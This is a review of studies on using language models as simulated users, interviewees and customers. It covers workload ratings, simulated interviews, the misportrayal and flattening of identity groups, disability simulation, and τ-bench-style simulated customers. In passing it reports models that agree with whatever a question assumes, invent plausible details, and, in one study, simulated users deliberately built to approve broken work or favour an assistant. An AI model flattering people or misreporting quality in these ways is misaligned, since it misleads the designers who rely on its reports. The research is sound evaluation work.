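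Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the same tasks under four prompting strategies. It acted either as a person or as an AI estimating a person's workload, and it either only read the task materials or did the task before rating it. The table gives the average total scores.

| Task and version | People | AI role, reading | AI role, doing | Human role, reading | Human role, doing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email, ordinary | 288 | 84 | 91 | 72 | 57 |
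| Email, more complex | 318 | 133 | 144 | 118 | 92 |
| Email, poorly presented | 308 | 223 | 191 | 232 | 112 |
| Shop, ordinary | 122 | 140 | 134 | 139 | 119 |
| Shop, more complex | 158 | 314 | 226 | 336 | 185 |
| Shop, poorly presented | 201 | 247 | 164 | 257 | 150 |
| Chatbot, ordinary | 277 | 199 | 128 | 194 | 102 |
| Chatbot, more complex | 345 | 291 | 179 | 305 | 138 |
| Chatbot, poorly presented | 314 | 215 | 173 | 218 | 133 |

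Agents' ratings correlated most strongly with human ratings in all three tasks when the agents played a person and did the task, reaching 0.83 for the chatbot. But this strategy also gave the lowest scores for the email and chatbot tasks, less than half of what people reported. It rated writing an ordinary email at 57 out of 600, so its scores would be a poor guide to whether the task is too demanding.

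The correlation is also easier to achieve than it sounds, because Kuo and colleagues calculated it across 54 averages that included all six scales. A model could predict that writing an email takes mental effort but hardly any physical effort without using any details of the particular email. Subtracting each scale's average first, as Ahn and colleagues did with survey questions, would show how much agreement remains.

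Kuo and colleagues reduced the errors by fitting a line that converted agent scores into human ones. They tested the line on the same data they had used to fit it, so the improvement might be smaller on a new task. Converting the averages also would not restore the differences between people. Judging from the standard errors, people's totals for the ordinary email had a standard deviation of about 140 points, compared with about 10 for the agent that played a person and did the task.

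Under every strategy, the agents correctly gave both deliberately harder versions higher workload ratings than the ordinary one. This is encouraging for a team that wants to know whether a redesign has made a page more demanding. But the experiment included no change that left workload the same, so it cannot show how often agents would report a difference that people don't feel.

The agents did worse at judging which of the two changes was more demanding. In the shop, people rated poor presentation harder than added complexity by 42 points. Under all four strategies, the agents rated added complexity harder, by 34 to 79 points. A shop relying on the agents would have simplified its checkout rules first, although customers would have gained more from visible product names and clear sizes. The agents' written explanations mentioned the confusing size numbers but not the hidden names, which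 suggests one reason for the difference. An agent working from screenshots may not find hovering over pictures as tedious as people do.

The strategies also reversed the order for the email task, but the difference in the human data was only 9 points and not statistically significant. Kuo and colleagues repeated this task with Claude Opus 5 and GPT 5.5 and found the same order as with Gemini. That suggests the agents share a tendency, though the shop task would have been a better test because its human result was clearer. For the chatbot, all four strategies matched the human finding that added complexity was worse, but the difference was not significant when the agents did the task.

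Eleven of the 54 people who used the shop differed from the human average and ranked the two changes as the agents did. A team could not have identified those 11 in advance, and the other customers would still have had to hover over each picture to find out what it was.

Kuo and colleagues advise using agents to compare a design with its earlier version, not to choose between two different changes. Their tool, WebSim, supports the first kind of comparison by giving the agent its scores and comments from earlier versions, so that the new ratings are on the same scale. This may make the scores more consistent, but it could also bias them toward improvement, because the agent can infer that developers usually intend a new version to be easier. A team could check for this bias by submitting the same version twice and seeing whether the score falls.

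## Interviews and the portrayal of particular groups

A workload rating is a single number, but an interviewer wants to learn what happened and why it mattered, including things they hadn't thought to ask about. Language models can easily write such accounts. A team that already knows the people described can check the accounts, but it also has the least need for them.

### An early test with video games

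In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Generating Synthetic HCI Research Data*, Hämäläinen, Tavast and Kunnari (2023) had GPT-3 describe what it is like to experience a video game as art, a subject that no model-based user could handle. Another research team had already collected descriptions of such experiences from 178 people, but published them too late for the original GPT-3 models to have been trained on them. Hämäläinen and colleagues wrote that team's question into an interview transcript and had GPT-3 continue with the participant's reply.

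Each of 155 people then read ten real answers and ten generated ones. They judged 54% of the real answers and 60% of the generated ones to be human-written. More than half mentioned emotion or feeling as a sign of a human writer, and many of the generated answers they mistook for human ones described feelings at length.

The gap between 54% and 60% is uncertain. The test used only 50 texts from each source, and the share of judges who thought a text was human ranged from about 22% to 89% depending on the text, so a different selection might have closed the gap. The generated answers were also longer (142 words on average, against 81), and the researchers automatically replaced very short or repetitive ones but kept every human answer, however careless. Still, the judges clearly could not identify GPT-3's answers reliably.

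The content was weaker than the style. The researchers read another 200 generated answers and accepted an average of 64% as valid with the basic prompt and 79% with a more specific one. Rambling and evasive answers were easy to spot. But one fluent answer described looking after a baby in *Journey*, a real game with no baby in it, and only someone who knew the game would notice the error.

In 178 complete generated interviews, the reasons for calling a game art were similar to those people gave, with story and music near the top, but the games named were far less varied. People mentioned *Journey* seven times. It appeared 44 times with an older version of GPT-3, and in 151 of the 178 interviews with a newer version, which OpenAI had tuned on user feedback. A studio using the newer version to learn which games move people would have concluded that *Journey* was essentially the only one.

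Hämäläinen and colleagues tested only one topic. They did not try to represent particular groups or ask whether researchers would find the output useful. Each interview used the same three questions, with no follow-up questions to probe the answers. Hämäläinen has since said, in Aalto University's *Chat AIs can role play humans in surveys and pilot studies*, that language models "cannot and should not replace real participants", but may help with early exploration and piloting.

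### Nineteen researchers interview a model

In *Simulacrum of Stories*, Kapania, Agnew and colleagues (2024) asked people who knew what real participants had said to judge the content of simulated answers. They recruited 19 researchers with interviewing experience, 16 of them academics, and asked each to bring a transcript from a recent project, on subjects such as gig work, remote learning and technology for older people. Each researcher wrote a persona prompt for GPT-4 Turbo, then spent 30 to 45 minutes asking it their own interview questions. On average, the researchers tried two or three personas and asked nine questions.

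Most of the researchers were sceptical beforehand, and the model's first answers surprised them. Henri (all names are pseudonyms) studies older adults, and the model produced complaints about having no say over daily routines in care homes that closely matched what his participants had told him. Nadia found no glaring factual errors. She also realised that because she often recruits through social media, her own samples may miss the same people as a model trained mostly on online text.

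The researchers found problems when they asked further questions. Mario complained of "detail without depth". The answers averaged about 360 words, partly because the study's suggested prompt asked for detailed responses. Sophia, who studies gig work, received an answer that mentioned an "unsafe neighborhood" but gave too little context for her to analyse how gender and race affect workers' safety. By contrast, real drivers had told another researcher, Daria, about particular incidents, such as a car breaking down on a Saturday evening.

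The simulated participants were also too agreeable. Daria had assumed that ride-hailing apps tell drivers very little. Some real drivers contradicted her, but the model tended to accept whatever a question assumed, and the tone of its answers changed when she asked about "experiences with information" instead of "transparency concerns". Elliot found that a simulated worker listed benefits of workplace software that managers believe in but workers don't necessarily experience. A company that relied on this interview could conclude that its staff welcomed the software.

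Henri's example of what a model misses also shows that the simulation was held to a demanding standard. Occupational therapists first told him that they try not to separate people with dementia from other residents, but on the fourth day they admitted that they have to during many activities. The simulated answers resembled the first, by-the-book answer, which a single short interview with a real therapist would also have produced. A company that normally talks to each customer for 20 minutes might therefore lose less by simulating interviews than these researchers would.

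Cameron compared two personas for a study of university admissions. When the persona was described only as an applicant who had got into an Ivy League university, the model portrayed someone who had prepared early and had plenty of resources and family support. The other persona was an 18-year-old, low-income Latina from Texas who would be the first in her family to attend university. Her answers focused on what her community lacked and overlooked its strengths. Adding more detail did not solve the problem, because when Nolan wrote a long persona, the model mostly repeated it back.

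The study by Kapania and colleagues helps identify faults to look for, but it is a poor guide to how common they are. The participants interview people for a living and knew they were reading a model's output, and nobody compared the real and simulated transcripts blind. The study also used only one model, which is now old.

### What a better model could fix

Kapania and colleagues describe all these limitations as fundamental, but some concern accuracy and others concern ethics. In *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues similarly separate invalidity, where generated answers fail to capture what the researcher is studying, from epistemic injustice, where models systematically misrepresent certain groups as sources of knowledge.

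Developers could probably fix the agreeable tone and the excessive length, since both depend heavily on training and prompts. Vagueness is harder to fix. The driver's story was useful because it happened. A better model could easily invent a breakdown on a Saturday evening and name the street, but those details would only make the invention harder to recognise. Digital twins are a partial exception because they can draw on events that a real person reported, though not on events that nobody asked that person about.

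The consent problem mainly concerns the model's training data. People who post on a forum have not agreed to take part in a study, and Kapania and colleagues worry that a simulated interview could expose things they meant for each other, such as workers' tactics for resisting a platform. A developer could reduce this problem by training only on text from people who had agreed to this use. A real participant can also decline to answer. One gig worker clearly knew more about a sensitive subject than he was comfortable telling Sophia, whereas a model might answer such a question anyway.

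Even a more accurate simulation would not let participants speak for themselves. If a simulation perfectly predicted what transgender patients would say about a clinic's booking form, the clinic would have the right answers, but the patients would have had no chance to object to the questions or raise a different problem. Nikita, who studies activism, expressed the participant's side as "I wanna be heard." This objection matters little when the decision is about the colour of a button, but a great deal when it is about a service that people depend on.

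Some of the 19 researchers thought a simulation might spare participants the harm of retelling traumatic experiences in interviews. One of them, Nadia, suggested simulating members of hate groups, whom she would not feel safe meeting. Others replied that leaving out real participants would do the most damage in research on sensitive topics. The researchers did not agree on any use, but most thought a model could at best help test interview questions before a study.

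### Rehearsing an interview

*Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents Rehearsim, a tool built for this purpose. The researcher describes a study and its target population, and the tool proposes subgroups. It then finds published research on each chosen subgroup and writes participant profiles from it. The researcher can remove sources and edit the profiles before the simulated interviews begin. GPT-5.5 simulates some participants and Claude Sonnet 5 the others, to make the answers less alike. Finally, the tool groups the answers into themes and links each quotation to the question that produced it, but it never rewrites the interview questions itself.

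Twenty-one researchers tried the tool with their own studies, and 17 revised their plans. Between them, they reworded 11 questions and added 12. One, who was studying how students order food on DoorDash, realized from a simulated answer that her question assumed people already knew what they wanted to eat. Another had planned to interview AI users in general until the tool suggested people who avoid AI for some tasks. A third noticed that none of the simulated participants had mentioned accountability, and added a question about it. Unrealistic answers could still prompt useful changes, as with UXAgent.

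The study had no comparison group, so some of these revisions might also have come from rereading the questions or talking to a colleague. Zhang and colleagues also did not assess whether the revisions were improvements or test the new questions with real participants.

The researchers' own impressions are not a reliable substitute. They rated eight aspects of their plans before and after using the tool, giving 168 pairs of ratings. The paper's figures imply that the rating changed in 119 pairs, but only 49 of those changes matched a revision to the same aspect. Where a rating changed without a matching revision, some researchers may have come to understand their plan better, but others may only have become more confident in it.

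The participants named several risks:

- **Weak questions can seem to work.** The model usually inferred what a vague question meant and answered it fully. One researcher said the answers covered so much that she "hardly wanted to insert any follow-up questions". Nine of the 21 raised concerns that the interviews were too easy or lacked realistic difficulty.
- **Some difficulties disappear.** A researcher who interviews Deaf and hard-of-hearing people found the model's language too advanced, so she could not practise the rephrasing that such interviews may need. When the tool played a hesitant participant, every answer began with "um".
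- **Researchers may ignore surprises.** One dismissed an unexpected theme because it came from an AI, although she might have pursued it with a person. Another said it was basically impossible to tell whether a surprising answer exposed her own mistake or the model's.
- **Themes can stick.** Several worried about carrying the generated themes into real interviews. One could already picture each of them in the results section of her paper, which troubled her.

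Zhang and colleagues suggest addressing the first risk by simulating people who give short answers or misunderstand terms, though a pilot interview with one real person would better test whether a question is clear. A team could reduce the last risk by deleting the simulated transcripts and themes once it has revised its questions.

### Text about a group and text by its members

Cameron's two applicants suggest that naming a group in a prompt can bring in outsiders' ideas about it. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson tested this in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024). They compared answers from 3,200 people with those of four models from 2023, including GPT-4, across 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability.

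Their explanation begins with the training text. A blind woman who reviews a kettle online may have no reason to mention that she is blind, so nothing connects her words with the phrase "a blind person". A newspaper article about blind people uses the phrase repeatedly, and its author may well be sighted. A model trained on both texts will associate the phrase mainly with the article. When a researcher then prompts the model to answer as a blind person, it draws more on what others have written about blind people than on what blind people write.

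Wang and colleagues note that relatives and carers of autistic people may press for medical treatment, while autistic people may prefer accommodation and less stigma. If relatives wrote much of the text about autism in a model's training data, a simulated autistic user could give a design team the relatives' preferences instead of those of autistic people.

To test for this misportrayal, the researchers collected two sets of human answers for each identity. Members of the group answered for themselves, and outsiders answered as they imagined a member would. The researchers then measured whether the models' answers were closer to the members' answers or the outsiders' imitations. One of their six measures converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar answers are close together. For $n$ model answers $m$, members' answers $I$ and outsiders' imitations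 $O$, the comparison amounts to

$$M=\frac{1}{n}\sum_m\left[\min_{h\in I}d(m,h)-\min_{h\in O}d(m,h)\right]$$

where $d$ is the distance between two answers. The first term finds the most similar answer by a member, and the second finds the most similar imitation. A positive $M$ means that the model is closer to the outsiders. The researchers first removed words that named the identity, so that these would not decide the result.

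One question was what it is like to be a member of the group in American society. Six measures and four models give 24 comparisons for each identity on this question. Two political questions add another 48. The table shows in how many comparisons the models were significantly closer to outsiders.

| Persona | Life in American society | Political questions |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 of 24 | 15 of 48 |
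| Person with impaired vision | 18 of 24 | 27 of 48 |
| Non-binary person | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |

The high figure for White people fits the explanation, since White Americans seldom remark on their own race but other people may. On the political questions, the models' answers were also closer to those of outsiders in more than half of the comparisons for women and for Generation Z. This pattern did not appear when the task was to label a message as toxic or reword it positively, where identity made little difference to anyone's answers.

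These counts are better evidence of which group the model's answers are closer to than of how much closer they are. The six measures use the same answers, so they are not independent tests. In many cases, members' and outsiders' answers did not differ significantly from each other, so being closer to one group may mean little. The outsiders were also playing a part, as the model was, which could explain some of the similarity between their answers and the model's.

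Names worked better than labels for some groups. Telling the model that it was Darnell Pierre, instead of a Black man, usually brought its answers closer to those of Black men, and names helped similarly for Black women. This supports the explanation, because online text often carries its author's name. Names helped less for White men and women. A name also does not reveal that someone is non-binary or has impaired vision, so the method does not suit those groups.

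### Differences within a group

The second fault Wang and colleagues tested for is flattening, or variance collapse within a group. They compared 100 model answers with 100 human ones, using measures such as the average difference in meaning between two answers. The models' answers were less varied for nearly every identity and measure. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to fall into only three.

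Simulated non-binary people often complained that others ignored their pronouns, as if they all had the same problem. One real participant used both "he" and "they" and described this as "a bit complicated". A team designing a profile page from the simulated answers might add one extra pronoun option and assume that solved the problem.

Raising GPT-4's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, did not fix its lack of variety. At a setting of 1.4, its wording became as varied as people's, but only because it was producing nonsense, and its responses were still less varied in meaning.

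Wang and colleagues attribute flattening to the basic training method, which they say rewards the most likely answer. This part of their argument is weaker. The usual training penalty, cross-entropy, is lowest when a model's probabilities match the real frequencies:

$$L=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 q_i$$

Here $p_i$ is how often an answer occurs in the training text and $q_i$ is the probability the model gives it. Suppose 70% of a group's members give one answer and 30% give another. A model that predicts 70% and 30% has a penalty of 0.88 bits, while one that predicts 99% and 1% has a penalty of 2.00 bits. This training therefore discourages flattening.

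The later training that turns a model into a helpful assistant is a more likely cause, but all four models in the study had received some training to follow instructions, so the study cannot separate the effects of the two stages. Hämäläinen and colleagues' results also suggest this cause, because *Journey* dominated the interviews generated by the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned on feedback. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026) used models without that later training and gave them long backstories derived from life-narrative interviews. The simulations agreed well with earlier human studies, but estimates were less reliable for minority groups, partly because there were fewer similar backstories to match them with.

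Wang and colleagues predicted that newer models would not easily overcome these faults. That prediction therefore seems better supported for misportrayal than for flattening, though evidence from 2026 gives little reason to think that either has gone away. In *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), replacing a persona's entire demographic identity changed a model's survey answers by less than 2% of their error, and did not reliably move them towards the new group's real views. Attributes based on race worked worst. In Chen and colleagues' survey simulations, by contrast, demographics changed the answers far too much.

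More elaborate personas may not help either. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) describes a method that selects personas to match the personality scores of a worldwide sample. The selected personas' scores were about 32% closer to the human ones than those of the best earlier set, but, like weighting a synthetic panel, the method did not address misportrayal or flattening. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) argues that the underlying mistake is to treat identity as a fixed attribute. The same person may behave differently at work and at home, so a persona that always acts "as a woman" would be wrong even in a perfectly balanced sample. The paper also cites a review of 63 persona studies, only 35% of which reported anything about how representative their personas were.

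A team that only wants a wider range of ideas can avoid demographic labels altogether. Wang and colleagues asked the models to react to imaginary products, such as an app for renting other people's personalities. Personas with random hobbies and habits usually produced the widest range of answers, and for one model astrological signs also did well. Demographic labels were never necessary to get the most variety, and they introduced stereotypes, as when GPT-4, answering as a Black woman, opened some replies with "Hey girl!"

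### Disability

Designers simulated disability long before language models existed, for example by wearing blindfolds. Wang and colleagues cite research finding that people in such exercises do not behave like disabled people. One likely reason is that a sighted person in a blindfold experiences sudden blindness without any training, while a blind person may have used a screen reader, software that reads a page aloud, for 20 years.

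Exercises that simulate a disability can also worsen designers' judgement. *Stumbling in Their Shoes* (Silverman, Gwinn and Van Boven, 2015) reports that such simulations lowered people's opinion of what disabled people can do. A designer with that impression might remove features that blind customers use without difficulty.

A persona prompt can lead to a similar mistake. When GPT-4 was asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it wrote that the persona's views were "rooted more in the sounds, words, and feelings described to me". But the prompt had defined impaired vision to include colour blindness, which does not stop people from seeing photographs. Because the definition is so broad, the study's results for this group may also not apply to blind people in particular.

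An agent that reads a page as text, like those in UXAgent, may not be a good substitute for a blind user, because it receives the whole simplified page at once. Someone using a screen reader hears the page piece by piece and has to remember what came earlier, so a menu with 80 links could exhaust them even if it didn't hinder the agent.

Accessibility guidelines are another source of evidence, but judgements based on them may not match the problems disabled users experience. *NeuroDivSim* (Beckefeld and Detjen, 2026) cites a 2007 study by Petrie and Kheir in support of this point. For instance, a shop could satisfy a rule by giving every product photo a text description, but a description that just says "shoe" would not help a blind customer choose between two pairs. A language model that has mostly learned the published guidelines could repeat a guideline check the design team has already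 done and miss the same problem.

Beckefeld and Detjen's own tool, NeuroDivSim, deals with cognitive differences such as ADHD and dyslexia without having a model speak as someone who has them. A designer describes a situation, such as booking a hotel in a noisy office, and can add a screenshot. A language model breaks the task into steps and scores features of the task, page and surroundings from 0 to 100. The designer then checks and corrects the steps and scores, and the language model is not used after that.

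The rest of the simulation follows fixed rules. It goes through the task second by second, updating values for attention, fatigue and reading speed. The designer can run the same task with generic cognitive settings, settings based on research about ADHD, or settings based on research about dyslexia. If attention drops sharply while the simulated user fills in the search form, a rule triggers a recommendation to make the next action clearer.

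In the hotel example, the booking took 373 simulated seconds with the generic settings, 389 with the dyslexia settings and 399 with the ADHD settings. Beckefeld and Detjen chose the numerical settings by judgement and have not calibrated them against human performance, so the 26-second gap between the generic and ADHD settings results from their assumptions and is not a finding about people with ADHD.

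Ten people with experience in software or design tried an early version of the tool. They gave an average rating of 4.8 out of 5 for understanding its purpose, but some had trouble interpreting its results. The pilot did not test whether the tool's warnings match neurodivergent people's actual difficulties or whether using it leads to better designs. Beckefeld and Detjen acknowledge both gaps and warn that precise-looking scores could encourage "accessibility theater".

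The tool does not speak as someone with ADHD, which is still an advantage over a persona that does. A designer can see that a warning about the search form depends on an assumed drop in attention, then watch people with ADHD fill in the form and ask them where they lose track.

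## Simulated users as testers of AI assistants

An AI assistant's next message depends on what the customer has just written. A company can't test a new assistant by replaying old conversations, because the assistant will ask different questions and the recorded answers won't fit, so someone has to play the customer. Dou, Galley and colleagues note in *SimulatorArena* that studies with people are costly, slow and hard to reproduce, so developers often use a second language model to play this role.

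### How τ-bench works

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of this kind. It has 115 retail tasks, such as returning or exchanging an order, and 50 airline tasks, such as changing a flight. The assistant receives the company's written policy and tools for looking up or changing records in a database. The simulated customer receives an instruction that the assistant cannot see.

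In one task, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these things, she wants whichever saves more money, but she also wants to know both amounts. The model playing Mei makes the request, the assistant replies or uses a tool, and they continue until the customer's model ends the conversation. A program then scores the result:

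$$r=r_{\text{action}}\times r_{\text{output}}$$

The first factor is 1 if the final database matches the single correct outcome, and the second is 1 if the assistant has given the customer all the required information. Each is otherwise 0, so the assistant must get both right. For Mei, the only change to the database should be the return of the bottle, and the assistant's messages must contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64.

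This check is quick and needs no human judge, but it can miss mistakes. An assistant that returned the bottle without asking Mei to confirm would break the policy and still pass. The check also works only if each task has exactly one right outcome, so Yao and colleagues rewrote the customers' instructions until they found no ambiguity in trial runs. As a result, the simulated customers have more precisely defined goals than many real customers do.

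The main advantage of a simulated customer is that a developer can run it repeatedly. GPT-4o completed 61% of the retail tasks on average, but its chance of completing the same task in all eight of eight attempts was below 25%. A person couldn't repeat the same request eight times without remembering the earlier conversations. The simulation was also cheap, at 61 cents a conversation for both models.

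Later tests kept the basic design. *MUA-RL* (2025) explains that in τ²-bench the simulated customer can use tools too, for example to follow troubleshooting steps for a phone. *T1-Bench* (2026) covers more kinds of service and also relies entirely on simulated customers.

### Replacing the simulated customers with people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 Americans play the customers in all 165 τ-bench tasks, with three people per task. They then had 31 language models play the same customers. The assistant was GPT-5.2 in both cases. They compared four dimensions of behaviour:

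| Dimension | What it covers | People | One simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1, communication style | Length, politeness, repetition | 15.3% of messages polite | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| D2, information pattern | How much the customer reveals, and how early | 2.6 identifiers, such as order numbers, per message | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |
| D3, clarification | Questions, doubt, certainty | 7.3% of messages express uncertainty | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |
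| D4, error reaction | Emotion, accusations, changes of approach | 8.4% of messages change approach | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |

Each dimension contains several measures. For a measure $m$ with simulated value $M_m$ and human value $H_m$, the score is

$$\text{Dice}_m=\frac{2\min(M_m,H_m)}{M_m+H_m}\times100$$

GPT-4o's politeness therefore scores $2\times15.3/(49.0+15.3)\times100=48$. Averaging the measures in a dimension gives its score.

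The expected calibration error (ECE) compares how often the assistant succeeds with simulated and human customers. The researchers sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty, according to the assistant's average success with all the simulators, and calculated

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{5}\frac{|S_b|}{N}\left|\hat p_{\text{sim}}(b)-\hat p_{\text{human}}(b)\right|$$

Here $|S_b|/N$ is the share of tasks at level $b$, and the two $\hat p$ values are the success rates. An ECE of 0.10 means the rates differ by ten percentage points on average.

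The people also filled in a survey about the assistant, and the models rated it too. Eval is 100 minus the average difference between their ratings, as a percentage of the scale. The User-Sim Index (USI) averages all six scores:

$$\text{USI}=\frac{D1+D2+D3+D4+100(1-\text{ECE})+\text{Eval}}{6}$$

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Different groups of people scored 92.7 against one another, which is the human ceiling.

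The assistant completed 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that simulated users, completing 77.8% of tasks with the most favourable one. A company using that simulator would expect its assistant to fail at about 22% of tasks, but it failed at about 36% with people.

One conversation about returning an air purifier suggests why. When the assistant asked for a name and postcode, the person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and was later unsure which order it was. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and confirmed the order, the item and the refund method in one message. It finished in three turns, while the person needed eight.

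The difference could be larger with real customers. The participants were role-playing from written instructions, so they already knew what to ask for. The researchers also kept only conversations that a GPT-5 judge accepted as following the instructions. In a check of 51 conversations, the judge wrongly rejected six of the 40 good ones. If it tended to reject vague or careless participants, the filtering made the human sample more like the simulators.

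The simulated customers were also too generous. GPT-5.1 rated the assistant higher than people did, by 55% of the scale for resemblance to a human and 18% for overall performance, but it was slightly stricter about whether the assistant had completed the task.

People also often disagreed with τ-bench's automatic check. They judged 71% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. The check may still have been right in some of these cases, because a customer who cannot see the database may not notice that the assistant returned the wrong item. But a company that looked only at the automatic score would know little about how satisfied its customers were.

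More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. Fidelity clearly rose with general ability only in OpenAI's GPT series. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, compared with 74.7 for the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored slightly lower than the small Claude 3 Haiku. Companies train these models to be clear and helpful, which does little to help them imitate a customer who, for example, has lost an order number. Better models than these 31 are now available, but these results give little reason to assume that newer models are more faithful.

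### What the index hides

The USI gives its six parts equal weight, which can be misleading when a team needs only one of them:

| | ECE | D4 | USI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.081 | 93.5 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.119 | 87.6 | 76.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.339 | 59.9 | 62.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.081 | 48.9 | 60.3 |

For a team that wants to estimate how often its assistant will succeed, Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a better choice of simulated user than GPT-3.5-turbo. Its calibration error is the same as that between groups of people, and GPT-3.5-turbo's is four times as large, yet the index ranks GPT-3.5-turbo higher. Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting the index's components separately, which solves this problem if readers look at them.

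The parts also influence the ranking unequally, even though they have equal weights. Calibration scores ranged only from 66 to 92, and all but one simulator scored at least 78. D4 scores ranged from 43 to 88, so they affected the ranking more. Yet D4 is one of the weaker measures, because it counts emotional or accusing words anywhere in a conversation, whether or not the assistant has just made a mistake.

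The Dice formula also heavily penalizes small differences in rare behaviour. In one test, people asked for clarification in 0.8% of their messages and GPT-5-mini never did, which gives a score of 0. GPT-4o's politeness was off by 34 percentage points and still scores 48, although a designer would probably care more about that error.

The human score for ratings, 97.4, looks too high. It would mean that different people, after separate conversations, gave ratings that differed by less than 3% of the scale on average. Perhaps the researchers compared group averages for people but single conversations for simulators. If the true figure were about 78, like the best simulator's, the human total would fall to about 89.5, still far above 76.0.

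Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested whether such scores detect a bad simulated user by introducing ten faults, such as pursuing the wrong goal, favouring one assistant or approving broken work. The behavioural index from the Sim2Real study detected none. The scores from *VISTA* (2026), a toolkit for building simulated users, detected five, but were almost always higher for groups of simulated users that approved broken work than for normal groups. The researchers' own measures detected all ten, which is less impressive because they designed both the faults and the measures. The users in this study were building things such as apps and games, so the Sim2Real index might do better on customer service.

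They then used six simulators to rank nine assistants and compared the results with a ranking based on real users' reactions. Assuming no ties, SimulatorArena's simulator put 30 of the 36 pairs of assistants in the right order. A simulator based on Claude Sonnet 5 was more faithful to the behaviour of real users, both individually and as a group, but got 26 pairs right. With only nine assistants, this difference could be due to chance. Still, a team choosing between assistants needs decision agreement, and the more faithful simulator did not show more of it. τ²-bench's own simulator was the fifth most accurate of the six at ranking the assistants.

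### Different simulators and different customers

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, began by testing how much the choice of simulator affects an assistant's score. They kept GPT-4o as the assistant and changed only the model playing the customer. GPT-4o's success rate on the retail tasks ranged from 67.0% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the customer to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. That 8.9-point range is larger than GPT-4o's 3.5-point lead over GPT-4 Turbo on these tasks in the original τ-bench results. Two assistants' scores are therefore hard to compare unless the same simulator tested both.

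The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The Americans were either White speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), in three age groups. Participants in the other countries were all aged 18 to 34. Most groups had about 40 people, and each person did four of 18 retail tasks. The researchers had chosen three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, which they defined by how many times out of five GPT-4o had succeeded with a simulated customer.

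The simulated success rate on these tasks was 50% by design. American participants succeeded 45.2% of the time, but the gap between simulated and human results was larger at some difficulty levels. The assistant never completed the hardest tasks in simulation, but it succeeded on them with 30.8% of American participants. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded with only 39.0%.

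The result for the hardest tasks may be partly due to chance. An assistant that completes a task 30% of the time will still fail five times in a row about 17% of the time, so some tasks probably landed in the hardest group by bad luck. New simulated runs would probably have done better on them too. Such bad luck explains less of the error at 60%, but with only three tasks at each level, one unusual task could make a large difference.

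The table compares participants aged 18 to 34, with ECE in percentage points.

| Group | Success with people | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| United States, AAVE | 41.0% | 18.9 |

The differences in people's success rates between countries were not statistically significant. The calibration errors are also noisy, because each group had only about 27 conversations at each difficulty level. Even with a perfect simulator, chance could put the human and simulated rates about seven points apart at a typical level. The gap between 13.0 and 15.6 is therefore little evidence of a real difference.

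The difference between the two American groups is better established. Across all ages, the success rate was 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for AAVE speakers, and the difference remained significant after adjusting for age, education and experience with AI. It was largest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, although the older AAVE group had only 22 people. The study can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between Black and White participants. Even so, a company that tested its assistant only on the standard simulator would get a single success rate, which wouldn't show that some customers were getting worse service.

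The simulation would also mislead a team about why conversations fail. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with human ones. They blamed the assistant for 49% of the simulated failures and the customer for 40%. For the human failures, the figures were 24% and 62%. A team reading only the simulated conversations might concentrate on the assistant's use of tools. The human conversations contained more misunderstandings and half-followed instructions, which the team might prevent by having the assistant ask clearer questions.

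### When the tester changes the result

In Gröner and Chiou (2026), *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, the choice of tester affected a decision about which features to build. Gröner and Chiou tested a system that summarises articles and tries to learn each user's preferred style from their edits. They compared two learning methods with a baseline that learned nothing. In-context learning gave the model the user's last five edits as examples, while rolling preferences kept a written list of what the user seemed to like.

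In the simulation, GPT-4o wrote each summary and also played the user, who edited it for an audience such as young children or busy managers. Each simulated user worked through 20 articles. A method scored higher the less the user changed its summaries. Both methods beat the baseline after one round of editing, then stopped improving. A team relying on this result would have added one of the methods to its product.

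Gröner and Chiou then had people edit ten summaries each. The scores improved significantly from the first summary to the last only with rolling preferences, and the researchers doubted even that result. Participants using that method had mostly just deleted sentences. The method also took longer to load, so it may have driven away the more careful participants. Gröner and Chiou concluded that neither method justified the extra computation it required.

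The human experiment is too small to show which method is better. Of 76 people recruited, 64 finished. The researchers excluded 18 for finishing in under five minutes and another 16 for leaving the first summary unchanged. That left 30 people: nine with the baseline, 13 with in-context learning and eight with rolling preferences. With a group of 13, the study could reliably detect only a large improvement, of roughly 0.7 standard deviations or more, so it may have missed a smaller benefit from in-context learning.

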